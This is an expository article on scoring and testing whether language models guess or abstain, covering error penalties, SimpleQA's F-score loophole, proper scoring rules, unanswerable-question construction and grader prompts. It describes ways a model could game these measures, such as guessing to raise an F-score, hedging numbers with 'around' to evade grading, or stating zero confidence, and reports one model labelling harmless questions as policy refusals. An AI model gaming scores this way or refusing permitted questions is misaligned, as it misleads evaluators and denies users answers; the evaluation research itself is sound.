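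Studies of human exams raise a more awkward objection, that scores under a penalty reflect willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, an experiment using SAT history practice questions, everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for errors. When errors lost points, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Giving credit for blanks doesn't avoid the problem. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel studied about 10,000 maths tests in which half of the questions rewarded an omitted answer. On those questions, girls and women omitted more answers than boys and men, and scored lower as a result.

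It is less clear how much this affects final marks. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, found that women and abler students taking the Turkish university entrance exam were more averse to risk, but that this had little effect on scores. They defend negative marking because it improves accuracy considerably. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, a field experiment with more than 500 undergraduates in Spain, penalties did not harm female students.

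Language models also differ in how readily they abstain. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and have a one in five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses and gets 52 right and 48 wrong. The other abstains when it doesn't know, and gets 40 right and none wrong. They have the same knowledge, but their scores are 52 and 40 with no penalty for wrong answers, 40 and 40 with a penalty of 0.25 for each wrong answer, and 4 and 40 with a penalty of 1. Because the penalty determines which model scores higher, there is good reason to publish the numbers of right, wrong and withheld answers next to any combined score, so that readers can apply a different penalty.

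### The loophole in SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues summarise SimpleQA results with an F-score, which needs no penalty for wrong answers. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't score well by answering only the few questions it is sure of, or by answering every question and getting most of them wrong.

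Write C for the number of right answers, A for the number of attempted questions and N for the number of questions. The two shares are C/N and C/A, and their harmonic mean is

F = 2/(N/C + A/C) = 2C/(N + A)

Suppose that the model now guesses on one more question, with probability p of being right. A rises by 1 whether or not the guess is right, and C rises by p on average. The expected F-score becomes 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1), which is higher than before when

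p > C/(N + A) = F/2

So a guess helps whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the limitation, warn only that the F-score rewards guesses that are at least 50% likely to be right. The actual threshold is lower for any model with an F-score below 100%, and often much lower.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the question set down to 1,000 items after cleaning it and kept the same metric. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right. This threshold is lower for weaker models. Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2% on the original SimpleQA in 2024, which puts its threshold at about 4%. Our one-in-five guess would have helped seven of the eight models in that 2024 test.

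Guessing can raise a model's F-score even when it adds many more wrong answers than right ones. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of all questions right, for an F-score of 28.3%. If it had guessed on the rest and got one in five of those right, its F-score would have risen to 32.1%, and its wrong answers would have risen from 16.3% to 67.9% of all questions.

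The F-score is still better than plain accuracy. Haas and colleagues report that o4-mini beats GPT-5 Mini on accuracy, 23.0% to 17.3%, while GPT-5 Mini leads on F-score, 24.6% to 23.4%. But that lead is only 1.2 points, even though GPT-5 Mini answered 23% of the questions wrong and o4-mini answered 74% wrong. Subtracting one point per error would give GPT-5 Mini about −6 and o4-mini about −51. Wei and colleagues themselves recommend a fixed penalty to anyone who wants a single number without the loophole and is willing to choose a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

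### Scoring a guess by its stated confidence

Every score so far treats an answer as either given or withheld, so "My guess is five days" and "Five days" get the same score if the grader counts both as answers. A score can give credit for marking an answer as a guess if the model attaches a probability to it.

Some evidence from human test-takers suggests that this measures something ordinary marking misses. According to PsyPost's *Updating the multiple choice test reveals a hidden cognitive advantage in women*, the economists Glenn Harrison and Todd Swarthout and the philosopher Don Ross let test-takers spread their answers over the options according to how sure they were, with money at stake. Women scored higher than men under that format.

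For a model that states confidence c, between 0 and 1, a suitable rule gives

2c − c² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in another form. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence, c, and the outcome. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², and a wrong answer earns −c².

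If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the model claims, and it is smallest, at zero, when c = p. Honesty is therefore optimal, and the cost of a misstatement is the square of its size. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*. An honest answer earns p² on average, which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer it thinks most likely. Applied to study leave, with p = 0.2:

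| Reply | If the answer is five | If it is not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five days, 20% sure" | +0.36 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| "Five days, 40% sure" | +0.64 | −0.16 | 0 |
| "Five days, 100% sure" | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| "The handbook does not say" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest guess earns slightly more than abstaining, and claiming certainty earns far less than either. Doubling the stated confidence removes the benefit of guessing. A lucky guess gets only 0.36, while a right answer given with certainty gets 1, so this score rewards luck less than accuracy does. The credit shrinks quickly as the guess gets worse, and a birthday guess with an honest confidence of 1 in 365 earns less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. That seems right, because users don't want an assistant to offer such dates.

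This rule is closely related to the error penalty. An examiner could arrive at it by applying every threshold t from 0 to 1, counting the model as answering wherever t is below its stated confidence c, and weighting each result by 2(1 − t). A right answer earns 2(1 − t) at each threshold up to c, which adds up to 2c − c². A wrong answer loses 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) = 2t at each, which adds up to c². The examiner no longer has to pick one penalty, but the weights give more weight to low thresholds. The rule suits a reader who takes "20% sure" seriously. If people are likely to copy the figure into a form without the stated confidence, a fixed penalty of 3 describes the harm better.

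Some scoring rules that use stated confidence don't encourage honesty. The lecture notes by Kalai and colleagues describe one in which the model outputs a confidence c, gains 1 point for a right answer and loses c/(1 − c) points for a wrong one. If the model chooses c, it can state 0 every time and never lose points. The rule works if the examiner fixes c in advance, which is presumably what Kalai meant.

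The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but Damani and colleagues point out that adding it to a point for correctness can reward wrong answers. With stated confidence c, a right answer would earn 1 + ln c and a wrong one ln(1 − c). An honest 20% guess then averages about −0.30, whereas an answer that the model knows to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns exactly 0. Any honest answer with confidence below about 65% scores worse on average than that deliberately wrong one. The Brier score avoids this because it never subtracts more than 1. The danger may be mostly theoretical. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues also tried reward schemes that a model could exploit through its stated confidence, and did not show concrete evidence of exploitation on practical datasets.

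Plain accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. *SanSi* (2026) explains why for models that choose from a list of options. If a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected score is the probability that the model puts on the correct option. The model therefore does best by putting all of its probability on the option it estimates is most likely, even if the others are only slightly less likely. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained on such a reward will be overconfident for this reason.

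A test that scores confidence has to ask for a percentage, because an answer like "My guess is five days" contains no number, and OpenAI told models in its 2025 guidelines not to volunteer percentages. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The models' confidence rose with their accuracy but was consistently too high, which would have lost them points under the quadratic rule.

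### Why calibration error is not enough

Some tests report calibration error instead. The usual version, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence, measures the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and most models it tested had errors above 70%.

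Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show why calibration error cannot measure hallucination. A model that invents every answer but always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet has a calibration error of 100%. They add that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so an application may do better to withhold low-confidence answers from those users.

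Calibration error can mislead in less extreme cases too. The earlier model knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 60 with a one in five chance of being right, for 52 correct answers in total. It could state 52% confidence on every question, or 100% on the answers it knows and 20% on the guesses. Its calibration error is zero either way, but only the second approach lets a user tell its guesses from what it knows. The quadratic rule gives the first approach 27 points in total and the second 42.4. Abstaining on the 60 unknown questions earns 40, so the labelled guesses add just 2.4 points.

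### Telling the model how it will be scored

If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a cautious model and a bold one may both be behaving sensibly, and the hidden penalty then decides which scores better. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose an *open rubric*, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. They suggest wording like "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the points for a mistake, a right answer and "I don't know".

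Some human exams already work like this. Kalai and colleagues mention the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics contests and older versions of the SAT, all of which have deducted points for errors or given equivalent credit for blanks. The instructions stated the scoring rule, so students could plan for it.

Stating the penalty also lets a single model do well at every value, by guessing at t = 0 and abstaining more as t rises. If the penalty is hidden, no model is best at every value unless it is always right, because a bold model scores better when the penalty is low and a cautious one when it is high. The 2025 paper calls the ability to adjust to a stated penalty *behavioural calibration*. An examiner can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking for a confidence figure. The exact thresholds then matter less, and could even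 be random. GPT-5-mini is a simple example at t = 0, where it overtook o4-mini once it was told that wrong guesses carried no penalty.

Kalai and colleagues want these rubrics in mainstream benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, rather than in another hallucination test. A developer who reduces guessing currently gets lower headline scores, and one extra test can't make up for losses on nine others. The rule of abstaining when two answers disagree had lowered the accuracy of four leading models, but it raised their scores under every open rubric with an error penalty.

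The main objection, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that real users rarely state a threshold. The employee who asks about study leave doesn't add that a mistake loses three points. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly in a test and still guess freely in conversation, because following a penalty is partly just following an instruction. Closed rubrics are more like ordinary use in this respect. If their penalties fit each question, they could also test whether a model recognises for itself that a wrong answer about a lift's capacity does more harm than one about an acronym. Somebody would then have to put a number on each of those harms, and developers would probably dispute the numbers.

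An open rubric also keeps the three categories of right, wrong and withheld, so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess five". For deployed assistants, the operator can partly solve the problem of the missing threshold by stating one, even if users don't. The employer could decide how much worse a wrong leave figure is than no figure, then write the threshold into the assistant's system prompt.

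## Building questions that the supplied material cannot answer

A test of guessing needs questions that the model has no basis to answer. The examiner has to know in advance which questions those are, and the surest way is to create the gap deliberately. The examiner should also know whether a correct answer exists outside the model's reach, because otherwise no guess can be lucky. Study leave has a reference answer of five days, so a blind guess can match it. If the company had never set a figure, the test could still count guesses, but every number would be wrong.

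The usual constructions differ on this point:

| Construction | Study leave version | Can a guess be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage with the answer | Cut the paragraph on study leave from the handbook | Yes |
| Ask something the passage only seems to answer | Keep the entry on compassionate leave and ask about study leave | Only if there is a record of the true figure |
| Remove the correct option | Offer 3, 8, 10 and 12 days | No |
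| Invent the subject | Ask about study leave at a company that does not exist | Only if the examiner has fixed a figure |
| Ask about something after training ended | Ask about a policy adopted last month | Yes |
| Use a false premise | Ask why the company cut study leave, when it never did | No |

### Deleting the passage

In deletion, the examiner starts with a handbook that gives the figure, cuts the paragraph containing it, and keeps "five" as the reference answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a careful version, which replaces the passages containing the answer with five others that a search ranked highly but that lack the answer. Without replacements, an empty context would reveal that the question is unanswerable. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, mention a 2026 competition in which, according to participants,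 every unanswerable item came with no reference passages.

A variant of the same experiment replaces the correct answer in the context with a false one and counts only abstention as correct. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, this context is sufficient but wrong, so the variant tests whether a model notices an error rather than missing information.

The main weakness of deletion is that the answer may survive elsewhere in the material. For example, the handbook's appendix on professional development could repeat the five days. Kochergin and Konovalov measured a related problem, in which a search fails to return the passage that the test's makers had marked as containing the answer. A language model read the results that lacked the marked passage and judged that 28% of them still contained the answer with the weakest of four search methods, and 72% with the strongest. A small model, Qwen3-4B,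 answered 62–67% of these supposedly unanswerable questions correctly, but only 1% of the same questions without any documents. A test that relied on the markings would have penalised those correct answers. The remedy is to read what is left after the deletion and check that it doesn't answer the question.

Removing a passage can change the correct answer instead of making the question unanswerable. If the handbook opens with "This is a complete list of paid leave", cutting the study leave paragraph changes the correct reply from "five days" to "none". Without that opening statement, the correct reply is that the handbook doesn't cover study leave. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models on this distinction and found that, without special instructions, all three were more likely to answer "no" from an incomplete record than to stay uncertain about a complete one. The examiner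 therefore has to decide whether the handbook is complete and make that clear in its text.

Real documents already have gaps. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that privacy policies did not answer. About a third of the relevant ones were vague or ambiguous. Of the relevant and well-formed ones, 95.7% were about something that a reader could reasonably expect a policy to cover. Such questions are more realistic than those made by deleting material, but they have no reference answer unless somebody asks the company for one. Collections of natural questions also mix different problems under one label. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), "unanswerable" questions include those with false premises and ordinary ones for which nobody had retrieved the right article.

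### Leaving a decoy in the text

A question is harder to recognise as unanswerable when the passage contains something that looks like the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) used this idea in *Know What You Don't Know* to build SQuAD 2.0, one of the 16 datasets in *AbstentionBench*. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions whose answers were not in a given paragraph. Each question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a decoy, meaning a wrong answer of the right type. For instance, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but it does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which is the decoy.

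Roughly half of the wrong answers that people and programs gave to these questions matched the decoy exactly. The best of the three programs that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored at least 15 points lower on the test with these questions than on tests whose unanswerable questions came from automatic methods.

Human writers make mistakes, though. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 7 had an answer. SQuAD 2.0 also has no hidden reference answers, so any answer to an unanswerable question scores zero and lucky guesses can't be identified. An examiner who adds reference answers has to make sure the decoy differs from them. If the hidden answer for study leave is five days and the handbook also grants five days of compassionate leave, a model that copies the compassionate leave entry will appear to have guessed study leave correctly. Changing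 compassionate leave to three days would avoid that.

### Removing the correct option

An examiner can make a multiple-choice question unanswerable by removing the correct option, then check whether the model picks one of the rest. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, did this with two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA from the United States and AfriMed-QA from African medical schools. They removed the correct option from 250 of 500 MedQA questions and 245 of 490 AfriMed-QA questions, then shuffled the altered questions with the intact ones. The baseline prompt let the model return no choice. A "safety" prompt told it to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

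These are the shares of altered questions on which each model still picked an option:

| Model | MedQA, baseline → safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, baseline → safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% |

On the altered questions, the models picked a wrong option on average about 70% of the time at baseline and a little under half the time with the safety prompt. The prompt lowered accuracy on the intact questions by only about one point on average for four of the models, but by more for Grok 3, which had improved the most on the altered questions.

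These rates probably overstate how often the models would invent an answer in conversation. Exam questions often ask for the *most likely* diagnosis, and one of the remaining options is still more likely than the others. A student who has only seen questions with a right answer might pick it too.

The way a test offers abstention also matters. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers is correct" and noted in the prompt that such an option existed. Claude Opus 4.8 then chose a wrong answer on 18 of 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 on 12. These are newer models, so the lower rates can't be attributed to the format alone. The added option also appeared only in the altered questions, so a model could get a perfect score on them by always choosing it. The intact questions should include the same option as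 a wrong answer.

Models vary widely even within one format. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports results for eleven models on questions whose correct answer had been deleted, with an instruction that allowed them to respond "none". The share of questions they answered anyway ranged from 12% to 97.5% across models.

### Invented subjects, later events and false premises

Asking about an invented subject ensures that the model can't know the answer, as long as the name doesn't happen to belong to someone real. But it can make the test too easy. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, about real countries and made-up ones. The model's confidence in its own answers separated the two groups with a score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wagner's explanation is that the model's confidence drops when it detects a fictional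 name. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a question where everything looks ordinary except one missing fact.

The handbook test works better if the whole company is invented. The examiner writes a plausible handbook, picks a study leave figure and stores it in a separate file. The question then has a definite answer that no model could have seen in training.

Real facts that postdate the model's training also work for a while. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used additions to the video game Minecraft. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and 300 of the questions concerned pages created later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer is four, but the older pages describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Thakur and colleagues dropped questions containing words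 such as "new" or "recently", because these would have hinted that the subject was recent.

Two problems remain. The questions stop working once newer models train on the later pages, so the test needs regular rebuilding. Some of the new facts also follow old patterns. For example, new copper tools may well accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. Thakur and colleagues kept such questions on purpose, because a model may guess right by analogy without having any basis to be sure.

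Thakur and colleagues also found a reply that is easy to confuse with an admission of ignorance. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and would therefore give zero points, which is a false claim about the game. They label such replies separately from abstentions, even when a guess follows.

When a question rests on a false premise, however, it is correct to point out that something does not exist or never happened. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", contain a false assumption. Real questions avoid the artificial wording of invented ones, but annotators don't always agree on what a question assumes.

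A model can also easily pass this kind of test by objecting to every question, which goes undetected unless some of the questions have sound premises. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. When simply asked to answer, the model openly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

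### When the model already knows the missing fact

Deleting a paragraph removes a fact from the supplied knowledge but not from the model's memory. This is a form of *contamination*, where the test's content, or the facts behind it, appeared in the training data. One SQuAD 2.0 paragraph mentions the plague bacterium *Y. pestis* but not its discoverer, and the question asks who discovered it. A modern model can easily recall Alexandre Yersin, after whom the bacterium is named. Its answer goes beyond the passage, but it isn't a guess. Joren and colleagues think such recall explains most of the correct answers models in their study gave without sufficient context.

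The most direct check is to ask the model the questions without any documents. Thakur and colleagues call this a leakage audit, and also compare the date of each fact with each model's published training cut-off. If a model correctly answers many questions that are hard to guess, it has probably seen the later pages. A low score suggests that it hasn't but doesn't prove it, because a model may fail to recall a fact when a question is worded one way and produce it when the question is worded another way.

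Facts made up for the test are safer, as long as the examiner keeps them private. Once the study leave file is on a public website, later models may train on it.

### Know2Guess: separating abstentions from refusals

In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine most of these precautions in one test of 1,200 questions. Of these, 960 have answers and come from public question sets. They are split into better-known facts, lesser-known facts, and questions reworded to add a distraction, such as a plausible wrong answer mentioned at the start. The model should abstain on the other 240, which have no reference answers.

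The unanswerable questions come in three forms. Some ask about invented people or objects, such as the artist behind a mural in the nonexistent Alderport civic hall. Some combine plausible elements into a relationship that no source supports, such as the winner of a made-up medal for a radio series. The rest ask for a detail that the source leaves out, such as which of two editors credited in a catalogue was the lead editor. Reviewers checked every question and searched public indexes for an answer.

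Each model had to label its own reply as an answer, an "I don't know" or a refusal on policy grounds. Meng and colleagues counted replies they couldn't parse separately. Their *reliability* score is the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained where it should have. They tested nine open models on 1,080 of the questions, 213 of them unanswerable. The table gives five of the nine, with a calculated row for a model that always abstains:

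| Model | Right on answerable | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% | 57% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 33% | 81% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on more than a third of the answerable ones. Three of the four models missing from the table scored below 20%, the score a model would get by always abstaining. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, labelled 67% of its replies as policy refusals, although the questions were harmless. Counting those replies as admissions of ignorance would have made the model look very cautious.

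The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Shorter instructions raised Llama-3-8B's abstention on unanswerable questions from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 41% to 37%.

Meng and colleagues themselves found a serious weakness in the test. They trained a simple program to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using only the letters and words in them. It scored 0.98 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were signs that a question was unanswerable. A model could therefore abstain because a question looks invented, without being able to tell what it does and doesn't know.

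The contamination analysis is much weaker. Meng and colleagues used features such as how well known a public question is to rate the risk that it had been in training data, then tried to compare high-risk and low-risk questions that were otherwise alike. They could match only ten questions in each group. For Mistral, the difference in accuracy was −10 points with that match and +42 points with a looser one, so the comparison can't show whether contamination helped any model. The test does record the risk for each question, which most tests don't.

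### Separating wrong answers from unanswerable questions

A model that answers "six days" may have misread a handbook that says five, or may have answered a question that the handbook doesn't cover. Wagner studied whether the same warning signal can catch both errors. He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a question set introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). He sorted the questions into three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable but answered wrongly, and unanswerable.

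The models' confidence in the words they produced separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with scores of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions poorly, with scores of 0.54 to 0.67. On average, Gemma 2 2B was about as confident when it answered an unanswerable question as when it got an answerable one wrong.

Wagner then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations as it finished reading the question. The classifier separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 0.99. One of his own checks makes this less striking, because a classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.87. SelfAware's answerable questions were chosen to be close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but the wording evidently still contained plenty of clues.

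CREPE gives a fairer estimate because all of its questions come from the same forum. Using the words alone gave a score of 0.59, and using the models' confidence gave 0.50 to 0.58. The classifier on the internal numbers scored 0.69 to 0.73. So the models seem to carry some information about false premises that their confidence doesn't reflect, but far less than the SelfAware results suggested.

Using both signals may be worthwhile. Wagner set limits on how often a model could answer unanswerable questions and how often it could give wrong answers, then compared ways of staying within them. For Llama-3.1-8B, requiring both signals to be high kept 75% of the correct answers, while using confidence alone kept 31%. But there were only 16 correct answers, so that is 12 against 5. All five models are also small, and Wagner doesn't claim that the pattern holds for much larger ones.

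A test should record answerability and correctness in separate columns. If it has only a single "wrong" column, the total can fall because the model has become better at reading the handbook, even though it still invents answers to questions the handbook doesn't cover.

### Making lucky guesses rare

The type of answer largely determines how often a guess succeeds. This table assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and that the model guesses on all of 200 questions:

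| Answer | Possible answers | Chance of a hit | Lucky hits expected in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 50% | 100, give or take 7 |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 10% | 20, give or take 4 |
| Whole number from 1 to 20 | 20 | 5% | 10, give or take 3 |
| Country | about 195 | 0.5% | 1, give or take 1 |
| Full date within 80 years | about 29,200 | 0.003% | almost none |

The "give or take" is the standard deviation, which for n independent questions with hit rate p is √(np(1 − p)). At 5% this is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. A model that guesses every answer will usually get between 4 and 16 of the 200 right, so a score of 14 is no evidence that it did more than guess.

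Yes/no questions are clearly the worst choice. Joren and colleagues list them among the reasons models are sometimes right without enough context, along with questions that offer only a few choices, such as which of two bands has more members. The full date on which the study leave policy took effect would be much harder to guess than the number of days, unless the grader accepts the right year alone.

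Real answers are rarely equally likely. If half of all employers grant five days, a model that always says "five" will be right half the time, however many other figures are possible. Countries have the same problem, since a question about where a large software company has its headquarters favours the United States. An examiner who invents the handbooks can avoid this by drawing each figure at random. With k equally likely values, and no clue in the text, the hit rate is

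q₁ × 1/k + q₂ × 1/k + … + qₖ × 1/k = 1/k

where q₁ to qₖ are the shares of guesses that go to each value and add up to 1. The model's preferences cancel out. Drawing study leave from 1 to 20 days fixes the hit rate at 5%, even for a model that says "five" every time. The price is realism, because few companies grant 17 days.

### Measuring how guessable a question is

For real questions, the examiner has to measure the hit rate. The simplest method is to force an answer from models that lack the material. Meng and colleagues used a suitable prompt as one of their comparisons. It asks for only the best short factual answer, and for a best guess if the model is uncertain. They couldn't count lucky hits on their unanswerable questions because those have no reference answers. The examiner puts each question to several models several times and divides the number of correct answers by the number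 of attempts. If five models each answer a question ten times and four of the 50 answers are correct, the question's measured guessability is 8%.

Models can score far above chance on multiple-choice reading questions without the passage. On RACE, a reading test with four options per question, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash got 67% right with the passage removed and Gemma 4 26B got 48%. Random choice would get 25%. Some of the excess may come from obviously implausible options and some from models having seen the passages in training, but the score alone isn't enough to separate the two.

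Including a model whose training ended before the fact existed helps distinguish guessing from leakage. If the older model gives the correct answer, such as "five", as often as a newer one, the answer is easy to guess. If only the newer model is correct, and the answer is as hard to guess as a full date, the fact has probably leaked into its training data.

The examiner should run the forced test twice, once with no documents and once with the handbook after the deletion. If the handbook grants five days for every other kind of leave, "five" becomes a much better guess, and a run without documents would miss that. The examiner can then remove questions with a high hit rate, or keep them and record the rate. The filtering should use different models from the ones under test, because removing the questions that a model happened to guess correctly would understate how often that model guesses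 correctly.

### Answerable controls and the mix

A model that always replies "I don't know" gets a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions. Each unanswerable question therefore needs an answerable partner that is as similar as possible, so that the model can't tell them apart by style. Thakur and colleagues produced their 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions with the same steps. They also compared three language models as question writers and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording.

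An invented handbook can provide an exact match between an answerable question and an unanswerable one. The employee asks the same question in two separate conversations, but only one version of the handbook includes the paragraph on study leave. The model passes if it answers "five days" with the paragraph and abstains without it. If a third version omits the paragraph but states that its list of leave types is complete, the model should answer "none".

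Scoring each group as a whole makes this much stricter. *ClosureBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognize when a record is complete, uses groups of three related questions. Two strategies that always give a fixed answer reach 70% and 90% accuracy on single questions, but neither gets a complete group right among the 192 scenarios where the answer changes. In the handbook version, always abstaining or always guessing would also score zero.

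When a test reports a single combined score, the share of unanswerable questions matters because a model that always abstains gets a score equal to that share. SQuAD 2.0's test set is 49% unanswerable, so always abstaining scored 48.9, while the best program in the original study scored only 66.3. A smaller share lowers the score for always abstaining but gives more weight to knowing the answers to the other questions. In Know2Guess, where about a fifth of the test is unanswerable, Qwen2.5-3B ranks above Llama-3-8B. When Meng and colleagues gave abstentions half as much weight, the order reversed.

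An even split is a sensible default for measurement because it gives equally precise estimates for both kinds of question. With 200 questions of each kind, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With only 50 of each, the error is about 7 points. The examiner should report the two rates separately, then weight them to match real use. A model that abstains on 80% of the gaps and correctly answers 90% of the other questions scores 85% on an even mix. If only one employee question in twenty concerns something the handbook omits, the model's score for that workplace is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 90 = 89.5%.

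## Grading a reply that admits ignorance and then guesses

A grader has to label each reply before anyone can score it. Most graders are now language models that follow a written prompt. The label they give to "The handbook does not say, but my guess is five days" can depend on a sentence or two in that prompt, and published prompts differ on how to label such replies.

### The published grading prompts

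Wei and colleagues give SimpleQA's grader the question, the reference answer and the reply, and ask for one of three labels: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their template illustrates the labels with example replies about the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that gives Malia and Sasha as the answer most people would offer, then adds "but I'm not sure", is correct. Under the template, a reply may hedge or guess as long as it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A hedged wrong answer, such as that Obama's child may be named James, is incorrect. The guess about study leave is therefore correct if the true figure is five and incorrect if it is six, regardless of the admission before it.

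Hedging does change the grade in two places, though. The reply "Malia" counts as "incorrect" because it leaves out Sasha. A reply that names Malia and says the model isn't sure about the other child counts as "not attempted", although it contains the same half of the answer.

Hedging a number can also change its grade. If a paper has 120,000 citations, the template grades "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, on the reasoning that a vague figure neither confirms nor contradicts the true one. The template has no example of "around 120k", which would presumably be graded correct because it contains the reference answer. If so, a model could put "around" before every number and still get credit for its right answers, while many of its wrong ones would be graded as not attempted instead of incorrect.

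To find replies that this grader grades inconsistently, Haas and colleagues had it grade each reply ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and then read the replies whose grades varied most. One question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is seven, but the model replied that the show never gives an exact number. For SimpleQA Verified, they added more examples of non-answers to the grader's prompt. One is a reply that the provided text has no information about how many children Obama has, which is very close to "The handbook does not say".

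They also told the grader to judge only the part of a reply that directly answers the question, and they changed how it treats lists. A reply that offers three possible pairs of names without choosing one is graded incorrect under the original template but not attempted under the revised prompt, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. The guess about study leave is graded as it was under the original template, because it settles on five days. Small whole numbers generally have to match exactly, so "six days" is not close enough.

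*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, includes SimpleQA Verified and describes the desired behaviour as answering correctly or explicitly stating uncertainty. A reply that states uncertainty and then guesses wrongly fits that description, but the grader should mark it incorrect.

Graders don't always follow their instructions on this point. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, wrote 938 questions about Korean culture and found that the grader gave "not attempted" too often. One question asks who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award (Sumi Jo). A model replied that this person is generally called "Persona Non Grata", but that the lack of clear records made the exact name difficult to give. The grader marked this "not attempted" instead of incorrect. Under the written rules, the reply would have been correct if it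 had named Sumi Jo with the same caveat about the records.

Ko and colleagues responded with a stricter rule. They grade a reply as not attempted only if it explicitly states that the model can't answer and contains no alternative answer, explanation or guess. But their prompt also includes the instruction that uncertain replies which still attempt an answer "must be graded as INCORRECT". Taken literally, this applies even to correct guesses, which contradicts the prompt's own example of a hedged answer that counts as correct. They presumably meant only that such replies shouldn't be graded as not attempted. Still, if the reply is "my guess is five days" and the answer is five, the grader has conflicting instructions.

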